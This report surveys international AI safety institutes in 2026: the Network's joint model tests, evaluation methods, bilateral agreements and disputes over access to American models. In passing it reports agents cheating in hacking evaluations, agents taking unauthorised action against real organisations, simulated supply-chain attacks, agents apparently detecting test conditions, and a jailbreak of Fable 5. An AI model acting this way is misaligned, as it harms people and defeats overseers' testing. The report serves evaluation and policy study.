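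By then CAISI had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed. On 26 June the Republican senator Budd wrote to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios, about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). Outsiders can still learn how the centre thinks testers should work, but not what its own tests find. NIST, for example, is inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives people to carry out a task.

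Cairncross and Kratsios are also gaining control of the centre. In October CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, carried a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to them. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, says that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

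There is a reasonable case for the move. Supporters told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as a reason to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people who make AI decisions. Test results are of little use if they reach those people after a model's release. Britain's institute also has influence with the prime minister, and few people consider that a weakness. But Burnham had the institute publish its letter, so members of parliament and foreign governments could read the advice. CAISSI could gain the same influence without losing credibility if it resumed publishing its results.

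CAISSI's future role is uncertain. Leading companies agreed with Trump in the autumn to work with independent auditors. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, suggested that auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. CAISSI could do that verification, but with $10 million a year it could check only a small part of the auditors' work.

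These changes cause practical trouble for partners abroad. A Japanese official who had agreed a testing plan with Fall in May would have needed a new contact by August, and by November might not have known whether CAISSI or the White House could approve the plan. If the centre then sent Tokyo a reassuring result, the Japanese institute would have no published report to compare it with and could not tell who had decided what to leave out. The institute would do better to ask for the test questions, settings and raw scores, and to repeat some of the tests on a version of the model it can access. Repeating tests takes engineers and computing power, so the smallest institutes, which depend most on American findings, are the least able to check them.

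## Joint testing: how institutes evaluate the same model together

When the Japanese institute repeats an American test and gets a different score, it needs to know whether the model behaved differently or the two teams tested it differently. The Network has spent most of its effort on that problem.

### How the Network arose

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared that their institutes would work together on the science of AI safety. The Network first met in San Francisco that November and still has only its ten founding members. None is from Latin America or South Asia, although members arranged to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

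In December 2025 the Network's members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference, and CAISSI (then called CAISI) hosted. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator. The new name fitted American policy, since Washington had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. CAISI (2026) wrote that it would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. The Network's work changed less, because the joint tests had focused on method from the start.

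### One task, from choice to score

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Network's test of AI agents, programs that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. Members took such tasks through six steps.

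1. They chose the risks and the models. They settled on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and on two models of different sizes, only one of which was open for anyone to download.
2. They translated the tasks from English into eight languages, and native speakers checked the results. They also had to translate the agent's tools, which were imitations written for the test. If a name changes in the task but not in the imitation address book, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety.
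3. They fixed the settings. These include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the limit on tokens, the words and parts of words that the model reads and writes. They also defined a pass. Here the agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks the user what to do.
4. Singapore ran the main test on Moonshot, its open-source testing toolkit, and kept a record of every step each agent took.
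5. People fluent in each language marked the records as passes or fails. Two other models, acting as judges, marked the same records. Singapore kept the judges' marks off the main marking sheet, because members had worried after an earlier exercise that seeing them could sway people.
6. Members compared the results between models and languages, and looked into cases where people and judges disagreed.

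Singapore thus ran most of the tests, while other members contributed languages, grading and analysis. Kenya, for example, wrote ten of the fraud tasks. A small institute can take part this way without buying much computing power. But when one institute runs nearly all the tests, the results give little evidence of whether two laboratories would reach the same score.

### The exercises so far

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Size |
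|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three topics |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia reran one language each | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages |
| Agents, fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore; France and South Korea tried variations | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
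| Agents, hacking, July 2025 | Britain, EU, Australia | Two, unnamed | 119 puzzles, ten attempts at each |

In the pilot, the three institutes tested a downloadable Meta model on its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its command of several languages. They wanted to see how much small changes in method would affect the scores.

The language exercise covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese,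 Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

A judge model's ratings differed from the human annotators' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The ratings differed most often when an answer began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The answer mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge model rated it acceptable because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

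Singapore ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the results consistent enough to rely on a single run. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, with the same settings but a slightly different computing set-up. Local law and custom caused differences that matching the settings could not remove. Canada assessed the Cantonese answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious requests no longer did so in that context.

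In the agent exercise, the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These pass rates reflect both safety and competence. An agent failed the task if it published the password, but also if it refused to post any tweets or could not work the posting tool. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures, so a more skilful model could score higher without being more careful.

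The judge models did worse at grading agents than at grading chat. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually more lenient than people, so a developer that relied on judges alone would tend to get results that were too favorable. Seah and colleagues caution that the samples are small. With 156 tasks and a single run, a two-point difference is about three tasks. In at least seven English cases, the agent seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which may have changed its behavior.

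The hacking tests showed most clearly how settings affect results, because three members ran them. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the AI Office as one of the three. The three members used two collections of puzzles, Cybench and the easier Intercode, and each varied the settings from a common baseline. The choice of collection affected the success rate more than any setting did. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Chance also affected the results greatly. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles in some attempts and failed them in others, so an evaluator who tried each puzzle once could have got a misleading result. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

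The United States took no part in the July 2025 exercise, although the testers used its institute's version of Cybench. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of members' roles in the three exercises, found no later joint exercise. Pairs of members have also tested models together. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking. The British institute published that result within weeks of Senator Budd's letter about reports that the American centre had been ordered to stop publishing. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up the agent exercise with a joint test of how agents expose sensitive data in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking them.

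### Why two sites can score one model differently

Suppose two institutes give the same agent the same 100 hacking tasks. The first uses a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, as in the Network's baseline, and counts a refusal as a failure. The agent refuses 10 tasks and solves 54. The second institute uses a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 500,000 tokens, and leaves refusals out of its count. The table introduces these changes one at a time, using invented numbers.

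| Change at the second institute | Tasks solved | Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 100 | 54% |
| Higher temperature | 48 | 100 | 48% |
| Lower token limit as well | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Refusals left out as well | 40 | 90 | 44.4% |

The institutes' published scores for the same model differ by almost 10 points. The gap would be 14 points if both counted refusals the same way, so the difference in counting hides part of the effect of their different settings. The second institute would have reported 60% for the same answers if it had changed only its counting.

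Members cannot apply a standard correction, because the same settings affect models differently. In the hacking tests, one model's success rate fell at higher temperatures while the other's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that other settings had already narrowed the second model's choice of words. Token limits are equally hard to correct for. One model hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, yet doubling the limit barely helped, because the model was spending its tokens on unproductive approaches. Newer models seem to make better use of extra tokens. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising token limits changes measured capability, so a limit that was harmless in 2025 may now make a model look weaker than it is.

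Refusals are hard to count. The Canadian institute explains in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), that a judge model can systematically misclassify them and that people should check a sample. The paper also shows how much uncertainty chance adds. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right would probably score between 74% and 89% on similar questions, so a rival with 87 is not clearly better. The same calculation gives overlapping ranges for the two invented scores, about 44% to 63% and 35% to 55%. A reader who saw only the percentages could therefore attribute the gap to chance when the settings had caused it.

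### The Network's first best practice document

After San Diego, the members listed eight points of agreement and five open questions, which UK AISI set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance and report uncertainty. They finished their first joint guidance when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The Network, now called NAAIMES for short, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for independent evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. It covers existing tests and automated evaluations, in which software, often a judge model, marks the answers.

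An evaluator starts by deciding why the test is needed and what it should measure, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The evaluator then chooses a benchmark, preferably after reading some of its questions. A benchmark is of little use for comparing leading models if they all score near the top. It can also mislead if a model saw the questions during training.

In its advice on comparability, NAAIMES says evaluators should always mark answers in the same way. But they may prompt each model differently to find out the best it can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Two evaluators who follow this advice can still get scores that are not comparable if one measures typical performance and the other measures the best possible.

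In capability elicitation, evaluators try different prompts and settings to get a model to show what it can do, but they risk tuning these to the specific test questions. NAAIMES suggests splitting the questions into three groups. With 100 questions, an evaluator might explore with 3, tune the prompts on 75 and keep 22 unseen until the end for the reported score. A score from 22 questions has a wide margin of error, so the method suits large benchmarks better than small ones.

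Evaluators should also keep full logs that record every question and answer, the judge's marks, the model's version, the company that hosted it, the test code's version and all the settings. The host matters because the same model can perform worse on one company's servers than on another's. With such logs, the two institutes in the invented example could have traced the gap between their results to its three causes without rerunning any tests. Logs also help evaluators catch cheating, such as a model looking up the answers online. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its hacking evaluations.

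The guidance leaves out agents, red teaming and the interpretation of results. The Network therefore has no common guidance yet on testing for the risks that worry governments most, such as an agent breaking into a hospital's network. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They will have to consider how to contain agents as well as how to score them. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

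### Whole systems, secrets and small budgets

Several members also wrote their own papers on the questions left open in San Diego. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains the difference between a model and the product around it, using the example of a customer service chatbot. A model that makes things up might invent a historical fact, but a chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators access the product as its users do, with its filters, tools and memory in place, but cut off from live systems. It also recommends realistic tasks, so software that writes up medical consultations would be tested on summaries of realistic conversations rather than multiple-choice questions.

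This makes results more relevant to the buyer but less comparable with anyone else's. Singapore accepts that trade-off and lists comparability among the unsolved problems. It probably suits a hospital choosing a chatbot, but not an institute that wants to check a foreign colleague's findings, unless both can get the same product with the same tools attached.

Canada's paper on disclosure recommends openness by default. Evaluators should publish their purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and any conflict of interest. They should withhold data that could help someone build a weapon, working jailbreaks, and a large share of the test questions, since developers may train new models on any questions that are public. The public should get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as the Network's members may get more, and the developer may need full details of the flaws. The reasoning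 is sound, but it puts institutes outside the Network at a disadvantage. India's institute, for example, could read the published summary of a dangerous finding but might have no way to check it.

The French institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators who are short of time, money or access to models first ask which decision the test will inform and what result would change it. They can then begin with light tests and go deeper only where those find something. This is useful advice for a small institute, as long as its staff remember that a light test may find nothing because they elicited the model's abilities badly.

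### From institute practice to formal standard

None of this guidance is a formal standard, but its history shows how quickly ideas can spread outside the standards committees. CAISI had released NIST AI 800-2, its draft on running automated benchmark evaluations, for public comment by February 2026. By July the Network had built its own document on the draft, including its three principles of test design: comparability, realism and cost control. By contrast, SC 42's general specification on testing AI appears to have taken nearly four years. The United States had stayed out of the latest joint exercise, but its published work shaped the guidance more than any other member's did.

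In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI argues that testing finished models is not enough, because some risks now arise while a company is still building them. The institute published the paper on 12 October 2026, three weeks after the British prime minister promised at the United Nations to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely. It proposes to work out practices with developers and others that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it is not asking for powers to impose them.

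The Network has no vote in SC 42, so its guidance would need a sponsor, most likely a member country's national body. Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 this way. Countries outside the Network, including China, can amend and vote on texts in SC 42, which gives them more reason to accept the resulting method. But the process takes years, and developers may have settled on the institutes' version by then.

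Europe offers a shorter path because its code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. An evaluator who follows the Network's advice will have much of the evidence needed to show this, although neither the code nor the advice has been through a standards committee.

### Agreed methods and agreed limits

Two governments can run the same test, get the same score and still disagree about whether the developer should release the model. The Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and Singapore's institute acknowledges that there is no universal standard for passing or failing a system. Some researchers also doubt that scores are a sound basis for such a decision. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation,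 says it is very difficult to make sure that evaluators learn much from results beyond the settings they tested. A critic could conclude that governments are improving their tests while companies still decide what to release.

A limit is of little use until people can measure against it, as they can with the cylinder for toy parts. Suppose a law had barred any agent that solved more than half of the 100 hacking tasks in the invented example. The first institute would have stopped the agent at 54%, and the second would have cleared it at 44.4%. The developer would have had a strong reason to take its model to the second institute.

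That reply justifies working on methods first, but not waiting until they are finished, because new models keep making old tests obsolete. Singapore's paper describes a partial solution, in which evaluators name failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, then keep fixing and retesting until those failures no longer appear. This rule works whether the true score is 44% or 54%, but only if testers look hard enough to find the failures. Governments would have to agree on a list of such failures, which the Network's guidance does not attempt to provide.

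## Agreements between institutes, and access to models

Two institutes that want to share a dangerous finding, lend each other staff or examine an unreleased model need terms that the Network's guidance does not provide. They usually set these out in a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intended cooperation that is not normally legally binding. The Network's ten members can form 45 pairs.

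Governments have announced agreements for at least seven of those pairs. Britain is party to five, with the United States, Canada, Singapore, Australia and France (through the state research institute Inria). The other two are between the EU and Singapore and between Canada and South Korea. Britain also works with Germany, which takes part in the Network only through the EU. The two governments issued a joint statement on research, testing and international standards in June 2026, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Most of the links therefore involve Britain, and what several partners can learn depends on what British testers can see.

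Two institutes can agree on matters that are awkward to settle among all ten members. Suppose the Korean institute finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If it sent the prompt to every member, it would have to trust all their governments to keep it safe. If it shares the prompt only with Canada, the two can agree beforehand who may read it, where to store it and when to tell the developer. Two institutes can also divide up a test without waiting for the other eight to approve the plan. But those eight may never hear of the finding, and a small institute with several partners has to keep track of different terms for each.

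### Five agreements compared

The oldest of the five agreements in the table, between the UK and the United States, dates from 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) sets out its main points. Singapore reached agreements with the UK on 6 November 2024 and with the EU two weeks later. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information describes them in *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024) and *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describe the two agreements from 2026.

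| Agreement | Testing | Information | Standards | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US, April 2024 | At least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | Across all activities, subject to laws and contracts | Work with other governments on standards for safety testing | Joint tests of two unreleased models in 2024 and of Kimi K3 in 2026 |
| UK and Singapore, November 2024 | Develop testing frameworks together | Exchange between institutes, with rules on sharing and intellectual property | Work on international safety standards | Shared work in the Network; no separate test found |
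| EU and Singapore, November 2024 | Joint tests of general-purpose models | Expertise and good practice, possibly involving universities and companies | Activities on general-purpose AI | Shared work in the Network; no separate test found |
| Canada and South Korea, July 2026 | Explore common tools and methods | Risks, methods, tools, evaluations and guidelines | Support interoperable standards for evaluating frontier AI | None found after five months |
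| UK and Canada, October 2026 | Explore coordinated evaluations | Regular exchanges; intelligence channels for sensitive reports | Interoperable standards for AI security | None found after two months |

None of the five agreements appears to be binding. In the British note on the American agreement, the institutes "intend to" do almost everything on the list. The EU's agreement with Singapore is an administrative arrangement, a form the Commission uses for cooperation between officials, and a permanent secretary and a director-general signed it. The same two parties signed a digital trade agreement with legally binding rules in May 2025, so they could have chosen a stronger form for AI safety. Officials have good reasons to prefer the weaker form, because they can sign it without asking a parliament and change the plan when the models change, but it also lets a partner stop cooperating without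 breaking any promise.

The British and American institutes did more than their governments had promised in writing. The note states only an intention to carry out one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The Network's pilot in November 2024, on a downloadable model, would have fulfilled that intention. That winter the two institutes also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Public announcements went further than the note from the start. In April 2024, UK AISI wrote that the two institutes would "share model access", a phrase missing from the government's own list of commitments.

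By contrast, the EU and Singapore listed joint testing explicitly, yet a year later they were still reaffirming their "willingness to implement" the arrangement, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025). They also intended to "continue exploring" exchanges on evaluating language models, with examples drawn from projects on European and Southeast Asian languages. Even in the Network's joint exercise of July 2025, the two ran models in separate parts of the exercise.

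Some of that delay arose because the AI Office was not yet testing models itself four months after the signing, so it had few results to share. Officials may also have exchanged methods without announcing it. On personal data, the same partnership did produce a joint guide, which the Commission developed with ASEAN under Singapore's chairmanship. The guide helps companies use both regions' model contracts for data transfers. Companies can already use it, but the AI arrangement has produced nothing comparable.

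The five agreements differ most in what information the partners can share. The EU and Singapore expect exchanges that may include universities, think tanks and companies, an arrangement better suited to sharing good practice than secrets. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Four Five Eyes countries belong to the Network, so only six of the 45 pairs of Network members can use this route. The AI Office, Japan, South Korea and Singapore would need some other secure channel.

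Developers' terms limit what any two institutes can share. The British note makes sharing with the Americans subject to "national laws and regulations, and contracts". If a company lets the British institute test an unreleased model on condition that the results stay within the institute, the institute cannot pass them to its American or Canadian counterparts.

All these agreements mention standards, but none commits either side to accepting the other's test results. Britain and Canada come closest, since they want interoperable standards to "enable recognition and broad uptake" of good security practice. That could eventually spare companies from proving the same thing twice, though it concerns practices rather than certificates. The EU and Singapore limited their clause to general-purpose AI, which has no harmonised standards. Their officials can therefore compare drafts and methods, but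 there is no way yet to bring that work into European law. Canada and South Korea could take shared evaluation methods to SC 42 through their national bodies.

Staff exchange has moved slowly. The British and American institutes intended to "explore" it in 2024, and Britain and Canada used the same word in October 2026. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia does provide for exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. An engineer who spends three months in London would learn how colleagues get the best performance from a model, which is hard to write down. A small institute gains most from this but finds it hardest to spare the engineer. Australia's institute, for example, was still being set up when the agreement was signed.

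Thurnherr and colleagues sort possible relations between the AI Office and the British institute into four levels: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. The firm verbs in the five agreements ("share", "exchange", "consult") mostly belong to the communication level. For coordinated testing, the partners tend to use "explore" instead. The American agreement is the main exception, and both institutes behind it had models to test.

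### The EU's wider agreements with Brazil and India

The EU also signs broader digital agreements that include AI. Its Digital Partnership with Brazil, signed in June 2026, covers data governance, AI, connectivity, online platforms and digital tools for public use. Officials will carry it out through high-level meetings and technical workstreams, according to The Brussels Times. The most specific document signed alongside it is an agreement between Commission departments and Brazil's data protection authority on protecting minors online, and there is no comparable agreement on testing AI models.

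Singapore's example suggests how long that could take. The EU and Singapore launched their Digital Partnership in February 2023 and signed the AI arrangement 21 months later. At the same pace, Brazil would sign one in March 2028. Such partnerships' councils are supposed to meet every year, but Singapore's first met in February 2023 and did not meet again until December 2025. Brazil is also outside the Network, so the AI Office would first have to find out which Brazilian body should run the tests.

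The EU works with India mainly through the Trade and Technology Council of 2022. Ministers met in New Delhi in February 2025 and agreed that the AI Office and the India AI Mission, a government programme, would cooperate more closely. They mentioned research questions on trustworthy AI, large language models, and joint projects on tools for responsible AI. No joint evaluation appears to have followed.

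India could contribute a great deal to such an evaluation. In the Network's language tests, a judge model's assessments of Telugu answers often differed from people's. To find out whether a model's safeguards hold in Indian languages, European testers need people who speak them. India would gain a partner with a legal right to demand access to models, a right that its own institute and most members of the Network lack.

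### How access to American models changed in 2026

All these agreements depend on someone being able to test the most important models. In April 2026 the British institute was able to test one, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from this work and that Britain would cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

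Anthropic then prepared two versions of its most advanced model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, was for selected partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra protections against misuse. The British institute tested both before release.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from both models. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had found it. Anthropic answered that the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government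 should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the US government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explained that the company also offered American officials wider early access. The US government thus gained a say in future releases that the UK government did not.

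On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. For the first time, the British institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on the Financial Times. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, a week earlier. Some officials suspected that the White House had asked Anthropic to hold Mythos 5.1 back, but nobody confirmed it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

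Parliament also struggled to get answers from the institute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). In a letter published that month and quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute stressed its daily contact with developers and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Anthropic had therefore treated Britain like any other foreign country, despite the British and American governments' 2024 agreement.

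On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Business Standard wrote that a British official had confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

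American officials wanted to make sure that systems were safe before companies shared them with partners. Several AI agents had recently broken into real computer systems, and Australia had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal. A senior official also cited ownership, telling Politico that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The institute's test of GPT-6 Astra does not disprove this claim, since American officials may have finished their review first.

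The security argument has some merit, because every extra tester is another place from which a model or a working jailbreak could leak. But security is also a reason to involve more testers. The American government, the British institute and private teams had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release, and Amazon still found a way around them within days. Adding independent testers who use different methods would seem to make catching such flaws more likely. An American review that takes a few days does little harm, but one with no deadline could last until a model is already on sale. Testers can then buy access like any other customer, but they still need the developer's help to examine the model with its safeguards off.

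The British government replied publicly that its institute continued to work closely with Washington and the companies, and that "these risks do not stop at national borders". It had reason to play the matter down, because that same week Prime Minister Burnham was in New York presenting Britain as an honest broker on AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Ministers also lobbied successfully in private. By 12 October the White House had reversed its position, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. That day AI Minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request, and the minister did not name every model, so the announcement did not show that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1.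 Outsiders cannot easily find out, because the government gives no running commentary on which models the institute tests, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in January in *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | British institute evaluates an early Claude Mythos |
| 12 June | US order cuts foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | US lifts the order; Anthropic accepts a US role in future releases |
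| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without a British test |
| September | Institute tells Parliament that no organisation outside the US has the model |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request for US review first |
| 12 October | Minister confirms tests of Gemini 4 Argon |

### Partners without a frontier developer

Narayan said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, The Indian Express reported. The American government broke no written promise in September, because the British note of 2024 mentions joint tests only of publicly accessible models. Britain recovered its access through political contacts and its testers' reputation, and Kenya or Canada would have much less to bargain with.

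One response is to deal with the companies directly. Australia has memorandums with frontier laboratories, according to the Australian Government, and Britain has its voluntary agreements. Such deals help as long as the company's own government does not object. They offered no protection in June, when an American order overrode any arrangements Anthropic had abroad.

Another response is legislation. In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, and listed the lack of any statutory power to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, with power to delay or prohibit a model's deployment. A legal right of access would help against a reluctant company, but it would not settle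 a conflict between two governments, since a developer cannot obey both a British order to hand over a model and an American order to keep it at home. A developer in that position would probably leave the British market.

The AI Office faces the same problem, even though the AI Act lets it require access to models. The EU is a much larger market than Britain, so a developer would think harder before leaving. But during the June ban the Commission had no quick remedy. According to Minval Politika, it warned that security was a common concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners.

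A country might also build its own model. In the House of Lords on 16 June, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, argued that Britain could train one for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also records that the government prefers to invest in parts of the industry where Britain could gain leverage, and that it cited £500 million for AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. A national model would keep hospitals and ministries running if foreign services stopped, but testers could not use it to find out what Mythos 5.1 can do.

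For most countries, the realistic option is to learn from a better-connected partner. Burnham offered on 30 November to open the British institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. The offer could be valuable to institutes with a handful of staff, but a Kenyan official who relied on British findings would depend on London's willingness to share them, the developer's contract with the British institute, and Washington's permission for the test. When the White House held back models in September, any partner relying on British results would have lost them too.

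The partners could use their agreements to prepare for the next interruption in access. Britain and Canada, for example, could promise to tell each other when they lose access to a model and which tests they were unable to run. This would take almost no effort, and it would keep a partner from assuming that testing had found no problems when it had not been done. The published terms of the five agreements include no such clause.

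### Open-weight models as a substitute

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. No government can take such a model back from a foreign tester who already has a copy. An institute in Nairobi can run it on its own computers, change it, repeat a test on the same version a year later and share everything with a partner. This makes open models better than closed ones for training staff and comparing methods, and the Network has used them for that.

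In July 2026 UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had roughly the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap also held for Mythos 5.1, an open model would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027.

Access to closed models matters even if open models match them within months, because criminals can download the open models too. Testing a closed model on its release gives a government four to seven months to warn hospitals and banks and to fix its own systems. That warning is the main thing a partner without a developer needs, and it would get none by waiting to test the open model. The estimate covers only hacking, and the gap could be wider or narrower for biology or for an agent's ability to act alone.

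Testing open models also cannot replace testing the particular system that a country's citizens use. On 28 September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Nobody could have learned that by testing DeepSeek. Much of what protects the public from Fable 5 is outside the model, in separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. A tester needs access to Anthropic's service to check those classifiers, and ideally the company's cooperation.

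Some officials are wary of the open models because the strongest are Chinese. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on them "for obvious reasons". That is a sensible concern about running public services on a foreign model, but a weak reason not to test one. An institute can test a downloaded model on computers cut off from the internet, so nothing reaches its developer. Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, argued in September that Britain needs access to both American and Chinese models to regulate well (LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*). Britain already has access to the open Chinese models, and in July the British and American institutes tested one of them, Kimi K3, together.

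## China as a partner in standards and safety work

The British and American institutes could test Kimi K3 without China's help. China votes in SC 42, which any national body of ISO or IEC can join, but it has no seat in the Network, whose founders chose one another.

China is absent from the Network mainly because governments that see it as a military rival do not trust it. It had no safety institute when the Network formed in 2024, but Kenya joined without one. China has also taken part in safety diplomacy, signing the Bletchley declaration on AI risks in November 2023 and attending the Paris summit in February 2025.

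### How China writes its AI standards

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) handles AI mainly through the committee SAC/TC28/SC42, which mirrors the international SC 42 and also writes China's own AI standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry, runs the committee's secretariat. In July 2025 the committee had 602 member companies and 27 working groups, according to the *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) from SESEC, a European project that keeps a standards expert in China.

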